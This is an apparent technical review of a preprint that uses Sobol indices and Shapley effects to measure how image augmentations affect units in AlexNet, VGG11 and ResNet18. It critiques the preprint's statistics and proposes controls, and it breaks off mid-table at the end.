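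The flip's index of 0.16 is especially hard to explain. For a variable that is on in half of the runs, an index of that size means that switching it on shifts the mean output over photographs of all 1,000 classes by 0.8 standard deviations. If flipping affected only photographs of cliff dwellings, it would have to shift the output for those photographs by 800 standard deviations. The local blur alters only a small part of the image, but an index of 0.20 would mean that the size, tilt and position of its ellipse have a major influence on the output.

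Kharyuk and colleagues explain the lists mainly from what each class's photographs show, though a test with altered activations supports some of the entries. They suggest that "cliff dwelling" is sensitive to contrast, saturation and hue because its photographs have strong light and shade and large areas of brown. For the flip, they note that a cliff dwelling looks almost the same as its mirror image, but this would suggest a low index. They concede that the local blur is hard to explain this way.

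This kind of interpretation can fit almost any list. "Tree frog" appears in the grayscale list of all three networks, and the explanation offered is that the photographs are mostly green, so the networks seem not to rely on colour. But a high index for grayscale means that removing colour changes the output. The interpretations are also based on photographs of the class itself, which make up only one in 1,000 of the images used to compute the index.

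That leaves a cluster of extreme rows, a fault in the sampling or processing, or a very unusual unit. Since all five estimates use the same f(A) and f(B), one fault could affect all of them. Several checks would help to decide:

- Add the unit's first-order index for class to the 0.89. A total well above 1 would prove that some of the estimates are wrong. Kharyuk and colleagues have published their sensitivity values, so this requires no new computation.
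- Look at the lowest indices in the same lists. If some classes have values near −0.2, then +0.2 means nothing.
- Shuffle f(B) among the rows, recalculate all 1,000 indices and record the highest. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high a list of insensitive classes can reach with these activations, long tails included.
- Run 1,000 stacked images with the flip and 1,000 without it. The difference in mean output then has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, which is ample for detecting a shift of 0.8.

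A full repeat with new random inputs would be the strongest test, and only the 1,000 outputs of the final layer would need storing.

### When every pass draws a new photograph

More rows reduce random error, but if the code draws a new photograph from the class for every pass, the total indices will be inflated no matter how many rows there are. For example, if an augmentation has a true total index of 0.05, the choice of photograph has a total index of 0.60, and the two do not interact, the augmentation's estimated total index will be 0.65.

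First-order indices become noisier, since their standard error depends on the enlarged total. Going from 0.05 to 0.65 makes it 3.6 times as large.

The order of the augmentations, which has low first-order and high total indices, could be a case of this. Kharyuk and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to interactions and say that second-order indices indirectly support this explanation. Those indices are relevant evidence because a new photograph in every pass would not inflate them. But they would be enough to establish the explanation only if the interactions were large enough to account for most of the total index.

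However, the Shapley effects for order were also low, even though they divide each interaction equally among its variables. With eight variables, a total index of 0.5 made up entirely of interactions would give order a Shapley effect of at least 0.5/8, or about 0.06, and 0.25 if all the interactions were between pairs. The comparison is not exact, because the images for the Shapley effects had on/off switches and so received fewer augmentations, which means changing the order could have less effect.

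The preprint does not state how the photograph within a class is chosen, but either the study's code or its stored activations would show whether the photograph stays fixed between the A image and the hybrid image. Grayscale has the same setting in A and B in half of the rows. In those rows, the two images are identical if the photograph stays fixed, so f(ABᵢ) equals f(A) apart from rounding. If the photograph changes, hardly any of the pairs match.

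An experimenter planning a new study can add an unused column to the input tables. That column's total index must be zero, because its hybrid images are exact copies of the A images. If the index is not zero, something else is changing between passes.

### Giving the photograph its own variable

The remedy is to add an input variable that selects the photograph. Its column in tables A and B holds random numbers between 0 and 1. The code multiplies each value by the number of photographs available for the class and partition, and rounds down to pick one. With second-order indices, the new variable adds 2N passes, or 262,144 for N = 2¹⁷. Grouping it with class adds none, but the index for class then includes the effect of the choice of photograph.

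The partition variable can still have a total index well above zero even if the unit responds alike to training and validation photographs. No photograph belongs to both sets, so changing the partition always changes the photograph. The partition differs between a row and its hybrid in half of the rows, so if the choice of photograph has a total index of 0.60, the partition will have one of about 0.30.

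Kharyuk and colleagues found that partition mattered according to the Shapley effects but not the first-order or second-order indices, and they suggest that the choice of partition is essential to the networks "in a higher-level sense". Changing the photograph could produce this result by itself. One control would be to split the training photographs at random into two sets and use these as a sham partition. The real partition would need a clearly higher index than the sham one to suggest that the unit responds differently to training photographs.

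## What the indices showed in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18

Kharyuk and colleagues present most of their results as index maps, one for each unit and input variable. They inspected the maps by eye, then used two statistical analyses to look for patterns across all the units at a checkpoint.

### Patterns by augmentation

All three networks were strongly sensitive to grayscale, and hue also had a large effect. At early checkpoints, units with a high grayscale index tended to have a high saturation index, which makes sense because an image with zero saturation is grey. At later checkpoints, the grayscale index correlated more closely with the hue index.

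One possible reason is that early units measure the strength of a colour difference, while later ones respond to particular colours. Suppose an early unit subtracts green from red and sets negative results to zero. In a grey photograph, red and green are equal, so the activation is zero everywhere. Raising the saturation widens the difference. Removing colour and raising saturation therefore both change the unit's average activation over many photographs, whereas a hue shift raises it in some and lowers it in others. For a later unit that detects a frog's green skin, turning the frog grey or blue removes the green, but making it more vivid doesn't. The preprint does not test this explanation.

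A high index for hue may also partly reflect sensitivity to brightness. Image software usually shifts hue in HSV, which describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cautions that changing the hue this way also changes the luminance. For example, pure yellow and pure blue have the same value in HSV, but the usual grayscale formula gives yellow 89 per cent of the maximum brightness and blue only 11 per cent.

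Erasing produced local patterns in the first-order maps. These patterns may come partly from how the erased rectangle was placed. Its centre always lies at least a fifth of the way in from each edge of the photograph, so the middle is erased more often than the corners.

The local blur was hard to see in the first-order maps of some units but left a blob in the total-index maps. A blob near the centre is expected, because the blurred ellipse never reaches the outer 48 pixels or so of the photograph. More surprisingly, the blob also appeared in the total-index maps of the other variables in the set, which Kharyuk and colleagues attribute to their interactions with the blur. But interactions with class could leave a similar blob, because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. The first set of augmentations has no local blur, so if its total-index maps have the same blob, the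 blur can't be the whole explanation.

For rolling, the first-order maps show the bars along the borders that probably come from the moving seam.

The fixed sharpening step and the horizontal flip both left accuracy almost unchanged, but they had different effects inside the networks. Sharpening had low first-order indices and Shapley effects at the convolutional checkpoints, while the flip produced structured patterns in the Shapley maps.

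### Three units far from the input

Kharyuk and colleagues picked out three units to show that simple alterations of a photograph can still affect units deep in a network.

| Unit | Position in the network | Augmentations with a visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, features.7, channel 301 | Third convolutional layer, 384 units with 13 by 13 maps | Grayscale, saturation |
| VGG11, avgpool, channel 462 | Last checkpoint before the fully connected layers, 512 units with 7 by 7 maps | Erasing |
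| ResNet18, layer3, channel 193 | Fourth of six checkpoints, 256 units with 14 by 14 maps | Rolling, local blur |

Each unit's indices were compared with its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the activation divided by the absolute value of its mean. In the AlexNet unit, the higher sensitivity to grayscale went with a lower coefficient of variation, while saturation showed the reverse pattern. The VGG11 unit's high sensitivity to erasing did not raise its coefficient of variation. In the ResNet18 unit, the local blur left a clear spatial pattern in the index map but only a slight trace in the coefficient map. Across the networks, a unit's sensitivity to a single augmentation was as unrelated to this coefficient as it was to the variance.

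This is unsurprising, because an index is a share of the variance, while the coefficient of variation measures total variation relative to the mean. Suppose one unit has a mean activation of 10 and a variance of 1, and grayscale accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Another has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, and grayscale accounts for 5 per cent. The grayscale index is 16 times as high in the first unit, but the standard deviation due to grayscale is 9 per cent of the mean in the first unit and 67 per cent in the second.

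Sobol indices and coefficients of variation can be negatively related across units for purely arithmetical reasons. If two units each have a mean activation of 2, grayscale adds a variance of 1 to each, and their total variances are 4 and 16, then their grayscale indices are 0.25 and 0.06. Their coefficients of variation are 1 and 2. The second unit has the lower index and the higher coefficient only because other causes add more variance to it.

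The coefficient can also be high simply because a unit is rarely active. For example, a unit that outputs 10 for one image in 100 and zero otherwise has a coefficient of about 10. In the final layer, where outputs can be negative, a mean close to zero can make the coefficient very large even when the output varies little.

### Changes with depth

The first-order index for class rises towards the output in all three networks, while the augmentations account for a shrinking share of the variance. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that the units become more specialised in recognising the target. However, sensitivity to an augmentation sometimes stays the same or increases with depth.

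In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) also found that class selectivity increased with depth. They studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, and counted the classes among the 100 image crops that activated each unit most. They found no class-selective units in the first layers, but in the fifth layer more than half of the units had fewer than 40 classes among their top 100 crops.

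Training may not account for all of the rise in the class index. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that some units in untrained networks respond selectively to objects, and that these units become more numerous and more selective with depth. Running the Sobol analysis on an untrained copy of each network would show how much of the rise comes from the architecture.

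An augmentation's share of the variance can fall even if its absolute effect doesn't. Suppose grayscale contributes a variance of 2 out of 10 at an early layer and 4 out of 40 at a later one. Its index drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while its variance doubles. Even the doubling means little by itself, because activations in different layers have different scales. It is more useful to compare grayscale's variance with the variance due to class. If the class variance rises from 2 to 30, grayscale goes from causing as much variance as class to causing about an eighth as much. The later layer then separates the classes better, even though it hasn't removed the effect of losing colour.

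What the indices measure also changes with depth. ResNet18's avgpool checkpoint averages each feature map to a single number, whereas AlexNet and VGG11 still have small maps at theirs. Averaging removes much of the variance caused by moving a pattern within the map, so the index for rolling can fall at ResNet18's checkpoint even if no unit has learned to ignore position.

### Correlations between the variables

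To see whether the same units respond to different augmentations, Kharyuk and colleagues averaged each unit's indices over its feature map and computed Spearman correlations between variables. The correlation between grayscale and saturation, for example, is 1 if the units rank in the same order for both, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The shift in the grayscale correlations from saturation to hue comes from this analysis. Other results also fit what the augmentations do. The Shapley effects for the flip, rolling and rotation, which all move the photograph's content, were positively correlated, as were those for brightness and grayscale. The total indices separated erasing from the other augmentations at several early checkpoints.

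These distinctions faded at deeper checkpoints. Correlations between variables in the same set moved towards a common level, which Kharyuk and colleagues see as a smoothing of the variables' separate effects. The correlations of grayscale with saturation and hue fell to about zero near the avgpool checkpoint, except in AlexNet.

Estimation error could produce much the same pattern. As the augmentations' first-order indices shrink, random error accounts for more of the differences between units. If the errors are unrelated and as large as the true differences, a correlation falls to about half its true value. Grayscale is in the first set, while saturation and hue are in the second, so grayscale's indices come from a separate run and their correlation with those of saturation and hue should move towards zero. Within a set, the errors of the first-order estimates tend to be positively correlated,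 which can leave a positive correlation between the indices.

Splitting the rows into two halves would help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could compute the index for blur from one half and the index for rolling from the other. If the correlation between the two indices disappears, it probably came from shared errors. Correlating the two halves' estimates for the same variable would also show how reliable the rankings are.

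Kharyuk and colleagues extended the correlation analysis to isolated segments of AlexNet and ResNet18. They split each photograph into hue, saturation and value, and fed one of these at a time directly into a segment, copying it into every input channel. They compared the resulting correlations between variables with those from the intact network.

The patterns matched reasonably well, but each segment matched its own checkpoint no better than it matched others. ResNet18's segments resembled one another even when they were far apart, perhaps because its skip connections carry distortions forward. The preprint concludes that relative sensitivity to the augmentations carries through the convolutional part of a network. But a segment from the middle of a network does not normally receive a raw photograph, so any familiar pattern it produces may owe more to the augmentations than to what the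 segment learned. An untrained network would be a useful control here too.

### Telling the variables apart by their maps

In the second analysis, Kharyuk and colleagues tested whether they could identify a variable from its index map alone. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds weighted sums of measurements that best separate known groups. Each example was one unit's map for one variable, the measurements were the index values at each location, and the group was the variable. They divided the units of a checkpoint into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They did this for 100 random divisions and averaged the results.

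The variables were easy to tell apart at the first checkpoint and generally became harder to distinguish with depth. In the first set, erasing, rolling and class were the most distinct. In the second, local blur and class were the most distinct under the Sobol indices, while flip, rotation, class and partition were the most distinct under the Shapley effects. Colour augmentations in the second set were often mistaken for one another. Class, however, became easier to identify near the output, and erasing remained distinguishable even at the deepest convolutional checkpoints. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that erasing distorts the image too severely for the network to compensate.

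This analysis uses the shape of the maps, which the correlations discard by averaging over locations. But identifying an augmentation correctly does not show that any unit is specialised. If erasing produced the same central dome in every unit's map and rolling produced the same bars, the method would identify both perfectly even though all the units were alike. Erasing might therefore stay distinct because of where the rectangles fall.

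Accuracy is also hard to compare across checkpoints because the amount of data changes. VGG11's first checkpoint has 12,544 locations per map but only 64 units. With eight variables, this gives about 410 training maps, far fewer than the number of locations in each map. Its avgpool checkpoint has 49 locations per map and 512 units. Repeating the training-test split 100 times makes the result depend less on any one split, but adds no new units.

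### Colour-selective units in other studies

The importance of colour is the easiest finding to check against independent work. *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, by Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, defines a colour-sensitive unit as one whose average activation changes significantly between colour and grayscale images. This criterion is close to the first-order index for grayscale. When a variable is on in half of the runs, its first-order index equals the squared difference between the average activations with it on and off, divided by four times the variance of the activation. The main difference is that the Sobol analysis also averages over erasing, rolling and the other inputs.

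Most other studies start from the images that activate a unit most. Rafegas and colleagues averaged the image crops that most activated each unit and measured how far the average's colours departed from the axis between black and white. By this measure, 40 per cent of units were colour-selective in VGG-M's first layer, 30 per cent in the second and about 20 per cent in deeper layers. Converting a sample of ImageNet photographs to grayscale raised the network's error rate on them from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent. *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2016) had also found that colour selectivity decreases with depth.

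By contrast, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They took the image patches that most activated each unit, divided them into regions of similar colour, and varied each region's hue and colourfulness separately. Photographs that activated colour-sensitive units were also more likely to be misclassified when their colours changed. Both results can hold, because a layer may have fewer colour-selective units that are still highly sensitive to colour. The studies also measured colour selectivity differently.

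In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They took the 100 image patches that most activated each unit, converted them to greyscale and measured the change in activation. Colour selectivity was somewhat lower than in networks trained only to recognise objects. They suggest that learning from captions may have shifted some units from colour to the patterns needed for reading, but they did not test this by comparing the same network before and after caption training.

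Sobol indices can disagree with these methods even when both are correct. Rafegas and colleagues describe a unit in VGG-M's fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms. Suppose a similar unit outputs 10 for a mushroom in colour and 0 for any other image, and mushrooms make up one of 1,000 equally common classes. Turning the unit's top images grey reduces its response to 0. But grayscale has a first-order index of only 0.0005, because the unit outputs 0 for most photographs either way. The total index is 0.50, nearly all of it from the second-order interaction between grayscale and class. A search for colour-selective units in deep layers should therefore include the index for that interaction.

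### Are the units specialised?

Kharyuk and colleagues attribute the specialisation of units to learning. The maps show that units respond differently to the same augmentations, but they set no cut-off for the share of variance that makes a unit specialised. In a layer of several hundred units, some will stand out for any property you measure.

Research on real neurons sets a stricter standard. *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches* recorded cells in three colour-responsive regions of the monkey brain, showing each image seven to ten times, and tested every cell for colour tuning. Between 75 and 89 per cent of cells in these regions passed, compared with 27 per cent of cells outside them. A similar study of a network would count the units with a grayscale index clearly above the noise and compare that count with the count in another layer or an untrained network.

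The preprint could resample rows to check whether its ranking of the most sensitive units is stable. *Can neurons speak?* (2026) did a similar check after ranking visual features by how specific they were to each of three types of brain cell. It resampled the 7,186 bins of test data 200 times and ranked the features again each time. At least 15 of the original top 20 features reappeared in every resample.

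A specialised unit should also respond to one property much more than to others. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) measures this in CLIP using entropy, which is low when a few features dominate the images that most activate a unit and high when many features are equally common. One could similarly calculate the entropy of a unit's Shapley effects across the augmentations. A unit with a Shapley effect of 0.5 for grayscale and little for anything else would count as more specialised than one with 0.3 each for grayscale, blur and erasing.

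Even a highly selective unit may not matter much to the network's output. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) describes research in which the units most selective for a class were not especially important for performance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing such units improved classification. Both papers concern selectivity for objects, so the results may not apply to colour or position. Networks can also spread information over many units, so a search through single units could miss a concept encoded by a combination of them. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, presents Net2Vec, a method for finding such combinations.

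The comparison with specialised brain regions is even weaker. Cells in such a region lie near one another, but the order of channels in a convolutional layer is arbitrary, so a group of colour-sensitive units in AlexNet would have no location comparable to that of area V4.

### The analogy with on and off regions

At each location, Kharyuk and colleagues computed the correlation between an augmentation's index and the coefficient of variation across all the units of a checkpoint. They see patterns in the resulting maps similar to those in many cells of the visual system, which have an "on" region, where light excites the cell, and an "off" region, where light suppresses it. In some of these cells, one region surrounds the other. The researchers compare positive correlations to excitation and negative ones to inhibition.

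The resemblance is mostly visual. An "on" region belongs to a single cell, but each of these maps combines all the units of a checkpoint. The sign also differs in meaning, since a positive correlation means that units with higher indices at a location also have higher coefficients of variation there. Neither quantity measures whether an augmentation raised or lowered the activation, so the maps cannot distinguish excitation from inhibition. A larger total variance lowers the index and raises the coefficient, which alone can produce negative correlations.

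Chance could also create patches in these maps. With 64 units, as at the first checkpoint of each network, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.13, so values of 0.2 or -0.2 are common. Neighbouring locations receive overlapping parts of the same images, so their errors are related and can form smooth regions of one sign. The preprint compares small differences between the two augmentation sets' class maps to fluctuations in biological on and off responses, but separate runs with different distortions would differ anyway.

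A direct test would use the biologists' method. An experimenter could place a small bright spot at each position in a plain grey image, record whether a given unit's activation rises or falls, and repeat this with a dark spot. This takes only a few thousand forward passes and gives a separate map for every unit, showing where each kind of spot raises or lowers its activation.

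## Testing the indices by altering activations

A Sobol index measures how much of the variance in a unit's activation is due to an augmentation, but not whether the rest of the network uses that variation. Suppose grayscale accounts for 80 per cent of a unit's variance, but every weight from the unit to the next layer is zero. The index of 0.8 is correct, but removing the unit would not change the classifier's answers.

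Testing whether a unit matters requires changing its activation and observing the output. Kharyuk and colleagues did this with masks built from their index maps, mainly to check that the indices reflect real sensitivity. But whether a unit matters to the output is a separate question from whether its index is correct. A mask can badly damage a network even if the indices behind it are mostly noise, and the network may not need a unit whose index is correct.

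### How the masks work

A mask multiplies each activation at a checkpoint by a number that depends on its index. The preprint uses three kinds:

- A raw mask multiplies each activation by its index. An activation of 5 becomes 4 if the index is 0.8, and 0.5 if the index is 0.1.
- An inverse mask multiplies it by one minus the index, so the same activations become 1 and 4.5.
- A threshold mask multiplies the activations with the highest indices by 0, 0.5 or 1.5 and leaves the others alone. The cut-off is a quantile q of all the indices at the checkpoint, from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At q = 0.5 the mask selects the top half, and at q = 0.9 the top tenth.

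Three factors and five cut-offs give 15 threshold masks for each input variable, and two other masks bring the total to 17. Kharyuk and colleagues built separate sets of masks from the first-order indices, the total indices and the Shapley effects. The procedure doesn't change the network's weights, and they compare it to a drug that temporarily alters the brain's synapses.

They masked only the convolutional checkpoints. The final layer's outputs decide the class directly, so they did not mask it or the other fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG11.

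The raw and inverse masks differ greatly in strength. If most indices at a checkpoint are about 0.05, the raw mask removes 95 per cent of the signal and the inverse mask removes 5 per cent, whatever the pattern of the map. A negative estimate in a raw mask also reverses the sign of the activation. Threshold masks avoid both problems because they use only the ranking of the indices, although noise can dominate the ranking when most indices are small. Threshold masks also select many activations at once. At VGG11's first checkpoint, even the top tenth contains about 80,000.

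### Comparing accuracies across masks

In the first test, Kharyuk and colleagues measured the network's accuracy under each mask, once on plain photographs and once on photographs with a single augmentation. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of accuracies. This correlation depends only on how the masks rank by accuracy, so it is 1 if an augmentation lowers every accuracy without changing their order.

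The reasoning behind the test is that if the grayscale map marks the activations that respond to a loss of colour, masking them should affect grey photographs differently from colour ones. The correlation should therefore be lowest when the mask and the augmentation match. This is plausible, but setting the colour-sensitive activations to zero might instead make the network treat colour and grey photographs more alike, which could bring the two rankings closer together.

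Nearly all the published correlations fall short of 1 by a multiple of 1/408 (about 0.00245). That is the smallest possible step for a rank correlation of 17 values, so each correlation must come from one accuracy per mask. The study therefore either masked all the convolutional checkpoints at once or combined their results. A correlation of 0.998 means that the two rankings match except for one swap between neighbouring masks.

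The table shows some of the results for masks built from first-order indices. The "lowest other" column gives the lowest correlation under any mask that did not match the augmentation.

| Augmentation of the photographs | AlexNet, matching mask | AlexNet, lowest other | VGG11, matching mask | VGG11, lowest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | 0.819 | 0.772 (order) | 0.880 | 0.971 (grayscale) |
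| Grayscale | 0.949 | 0.963 (class) | 0.843 | 0.973 (class) |
| Gaussian blur | 0.919 | 0.956 (order) | 0.880 | 0.971 (rolling) |
| Hue | 0.716 | 0.846 (saturation) | 0.576 | 0.794 (saturation) |
| Saturation | 0.907 | 0.770 (hue) | 0.875 | 0.752 (hue) |

Kharyuk and colleagues name blur, grayscale, erasing and hue as the augmentations that best matched their own masks, for both first-order indices and Shapley effects. The match was clearest in VGG11, although it failed there for blur with Shapley effects. In ResNet18, blur and hue had their lowest first-order correlations under their own masks, at 0.968 each, but erasing and grayscale did not.

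Other augmentations matched the mask for a related augmentation rather than their own. Saturated photographs had their lowest correlation under the hue mask in both AlexNet and VGG11, and sharpened photographs had theirs under the blur mask. The sharpening result makes sense because sharpening and blur change the same property of an image. The horizontal flip gave correlations close to 1 under every mask, perhaps because it hardly changes accuracy.

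Across the 12 augmentations and three networks, the matching mask gave the single lowest correlation in about half the cases, for both first-order indices and Shapley effects. If the choice of mask made no difference, this would happen in about one in nine. The cases are not independent, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these maps contain some information specific to their augmentation.

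With total indices, the proportion was only about one in six. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that this is because a total index includes interactions with the other variables. Suppose the first-order indices at two locations are 0.02 and 0.10 for blur, and 0.10 and 0.02 for grayscale, so the locations rank in opposite orders on the two maps. If an interaction involving both variables adds 0.6 at the first location and 0.3 at the second, the total indices are 0.62 and 0.40 for blur, and 0.70 and 0.32 for grayscale. The first location now ranks higher on both maps, and their threshold masks select much the same activations. Drawing a new photograph in every pass would have a similar effect, because it raises the total indices of all the variables.

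AlexNet's result for erasing shows why a low correlation is hard to interpret. The masks for the order of the augmentations had the lowest correlation, which means they changed rank more than the masks built from the erasing map itself. Yet order has low first-order indices in all three networks, so its map may consist largely of estimation error. Masks with similar accuracies can easily swap ranks, and the most damaging masks all reduce the network's accuracy to about 0.001, so chance determines how they rank.

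Kharyuk and colleagues also grouped the combinations of mask and augmentation by how similar their accuracies were. Combinations with the same mask variable tended to fall into the same group, especially in ResNet18. They suggest that masking affects the network more than the augmentations do. If so, the test must detect a small effect of the augmentation on top of a much larger effect of masking.

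### Do masks favour the sensitive classes?

The second test concerns the lists of the five classes whose outputs are most sensitive to each augmentation. Many entries have sensitivities no higher than noise would produce, so outside evidence for them would be valuable. Kharyuk and colleagues masked the convolutional checkpoints, gave the network augmented photographs and recorded its top five predictions for each photograph. They then checked whether masking made the listed classes appear more often in these predictions.

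They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of classes two sets share divided by the number of different classes across both sets. Two sets of five classes that share one class contain nine different classes, so their Jaccard index is 1/9, or 0.111. If the sets share two classes, it is 2/8, or 0.25.

The preprint's main table gives the average overlap when the mask multiplies the selected activations by 1.5. The mask and the list are both based on first-order indices for the same augmentation that the photographs received. These are some of the rows:

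| Network and augmentation | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.0672 | 0.0791 | 0.0883 | 0.1007 | 0.1373 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.0812 | 0.0834 | 0.0872 | 0.0888 | 0.0661 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.0468 | 0.0397 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 | 0.0325 |
| VGG11, saturation | 0.0126 | 0.0098 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |
| ResNet18, erasing | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |
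| VGG11, hue | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |

Kharyuk and colleagues regard AlexNet's result for erasing as their strongest evidence. The listed classes are "screen", "television", "monitor", "lighter" and "pedestal", all roughly rectangular objects. An overlap of 0.1373 means that the top five predictions for a photograph include, on average, between 0.7 and 1.2 of these classes.

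### Overlap by chance

If someone draws two sets of five at random from 1,000 classes, they share 5 × 5/1,000 = 0.025 classes on average. The chance of exactly one shared class is 0.0246, and the chance of two is 0.0002. The expected Jaccard index is therefore

0.0246 × 1/9 + 0.0002 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0028

AlexNet's overlap for erasing is 24 to 49 times 0.0028, and ResNet18's overlap for contrast is 24 to 32 times that value. But of the 180 values in the preprint's table, 125 are between half and twice 0.0028, and 27 are lower. The 28 higher values come from only seven of the 36 combinations of network and augmentation.

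Even the high values are less conclusive than they look, because a network's predictions are not random. An undamaged network places some classes in its top five more often than others. Damage can make this imbalance much worse by pushing the network towards the same few classes for every photograph.

In the extreme case, a damaged network predicts the same five classes for every photograph. Its overlap with a random list of five classes is then 0 in 97.5 per cent of cases and at least 0.111 in the rest. With 36 unrelated lists, the chance of at least one overlap that high is about 60 per cent. The networks in the preprint may not have been so badly damaged, but a milder form of the same effect could explain an isolated high value. For example, ResNet18's overlap of 0.0888 for contrast would result if one listed class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", were among the top five predictions for 80 per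 cent of photographs.

AlexNet's value of 0.1373 is above 0.111, so some photographs must have at least two listed classes among their top predictions. But screens, televisions and monitors look alike, and a network that wrongly predicts one of them will probably rank the others highly too.

### A blank rectangle can look like a screen

A simpler explanation for AlexNet's result is that the photographs in this test had a blank rectangle, which the network may respond to as if it were a screen, even without a mask. The overlap would then support the class list but would not test the index maps used for masking.

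The overlap rises as the mask selects fewer activations, from 0.0672 for the top half to 0.1373 for the top tenth. This could be because the most sensitive activations carry the strongest bias towards screens, or because a smaller mask leaves more of the network intact and so better able to detect a screen-like shape. If the overlap on erased photographs were 0.15 with no mask, masking would have reduced it.

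ResNet18's list for erasing includes the same three classes, so a general tendency to see screens in blank rectangles should increase its overlap too. But its overlap never exceeds 0.0055, about twice the chance level. Kharyuk and colleagues nevertheless describe the findings for the two networks as similar, citing the similar classes and supporting supplementary results.

The test also gives little support to the puzzling entries for "cliff dwelling", which ranks first in five of VGG11's lists. For saturation, the overlap reaches 0.0126 when the mask covers half of the activations. For the other four lists, it never exceeds 0.0037, and for hue it is about a third of the chance level.

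A list with low overlap may still be correct, because a Sobol index has no sign. If erasing strongly lowers the output for a class, that class is sensitive to erasing, but amplifying the relevant activations may make the network predict that class less often. Kharyuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify classes that a mask suppresses. They also say that the class lists the test didn't support seem correct. On that reading, high overlap confirms a list, very low overlap may indicate suppression, and overlap near chance exposes a gap in the method, so no result would count against the indices.

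### Controls

The first control is to leave out the mask. Together with plain photographs, this gives four conditions:

| Photographs | No mask | Erasing mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal frequency of "screen" | Effect of the mask without a rectangle |
| Erased | Effect of the rectangle alone | Combined effect, as in the preprint's table |

The most informative condition is plain photographs with the erasing mask. If "screen" becomes a common prediction there, the blank rectangle cannot be the cause. Kharyuk and colleagues already ran masked networks on plain photographs for the correlation test, so they would only need to compare the top five predictions.

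A second control uses random masks of equal size. The experimenter shuffles the index values within a checkpoint, applies the resulting masks and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The real mask should have a stronger effect than nearly all the shuffled ones. Shuffling individual values destroys the smooth patterns in the maps, so a version that exchanges whole maps between units would also help. If the exchanged maps work as well as the real ones, the effect depends on where in the photograph the mask falls and not on which units it selects.

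Random masks can still differ from the real one in the strength of the activations they select. Multiplying an activation of 10 by 1.5 adds 5, whereas multiplying one of 0.1 adds only 0.05, and a unit that outputs zero is unaffected. The control mask should therefore match each activation in the real mask with one that has a similar average strength but a low index. Otherwise, a mask could appear effective only because it selects the most active units.

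The class lists also need a control. The predictions under the erasing mask should overlap more with the list for erasing than with the lists for the other 11 augmentations, or with random lists of classes that the damaged network predicts equally often. These comparisons would replace the value of 0.0028 with a baseline that accounts for the network's tendency to predict some classes more than others.

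Overall accuracy does not show which classes a mask affects. Two masks could both reduce accuracy to 40 per cent, one by making the network fail on frogs and the other by making it fail on televisions, and the correlation test would treat them as equal. To address this, Kharyuk and colleagues suggest using the accuracy for each class, or tables that show which classes the network confuses.

### Evidence from removing single units

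*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines the effects of ablation, the removal of units from a trained network. Removing one unit from a version of AlexNet trained on scenes barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy for a few classes. The most affected classes matched the images that visualisations of the unit had suggested.

The experiment then selected the units whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. In this worst case, removing five units reduced that accuracy by about 28 per cent, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40 per cent.

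Removing a unit can also improve accuracy for some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a unit in a fully connected network whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy for one class by 5.7 per cent. A mask that covers thousands of activations probably combines many such gains and losses, so its net effect is hard to trace to any particular unit.

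A fall in accuracy after ablating a unit is good evidence that the intact network relied on that unit in some way. It does not show what the unit responds to, and part of the fall may occur because ablation gives the next layer inputs unlike any it received in training. If accuracy does not fall, that is weaker evidence that the network did not rely on the unit, because other units may carry the same information.

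None of this directly tests whether a unit passes on the effect of an augmentation. For grayscale, an experimenter could run the network on a grey photograph and replace the activations with the highest grayscale indices with their values from the colour version. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56 to 34 per cent when the photographs are converted to grayscale. If restoring the top tenth of the activations raised it to 50 per cent, while restoring a matched random tenth raised it only to 36, the index would have found activations through which the loss of colour lowers accuracy.

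## Choosing between Sobol indices, Shapley effects and simpler measures

Sobol indices don't translate easily into a single set of percentages. When variables interact, a unit's first-order indices add up to less than 1 and its total indices add up to more than 1. Shapley effects give each variable one share, and the shares always add up to 1. Kharyuk and colleagues computed both Sobol indices and Shapley effects. For some questions about a unit, simpler measures are enough.

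### How Shapley effects divide the variance

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Owen applied it to sensitivity analysis in 2014, treating the input variables as the players. The value of a set of variables is its closed index, the share of variance that the variables explain together.

To calculate a Shapley effect, we add the variables to the set one at a time and record how much the closed index rises when each one joins. We then average over all possible orders of joining. The toy unit has first-order indices of 0.818 for grayscale and 0.091 for blur, and together they explain everything:

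| Order of joining | Grayscale adds | Blur adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, then blur | 0.818 | 0.182 |
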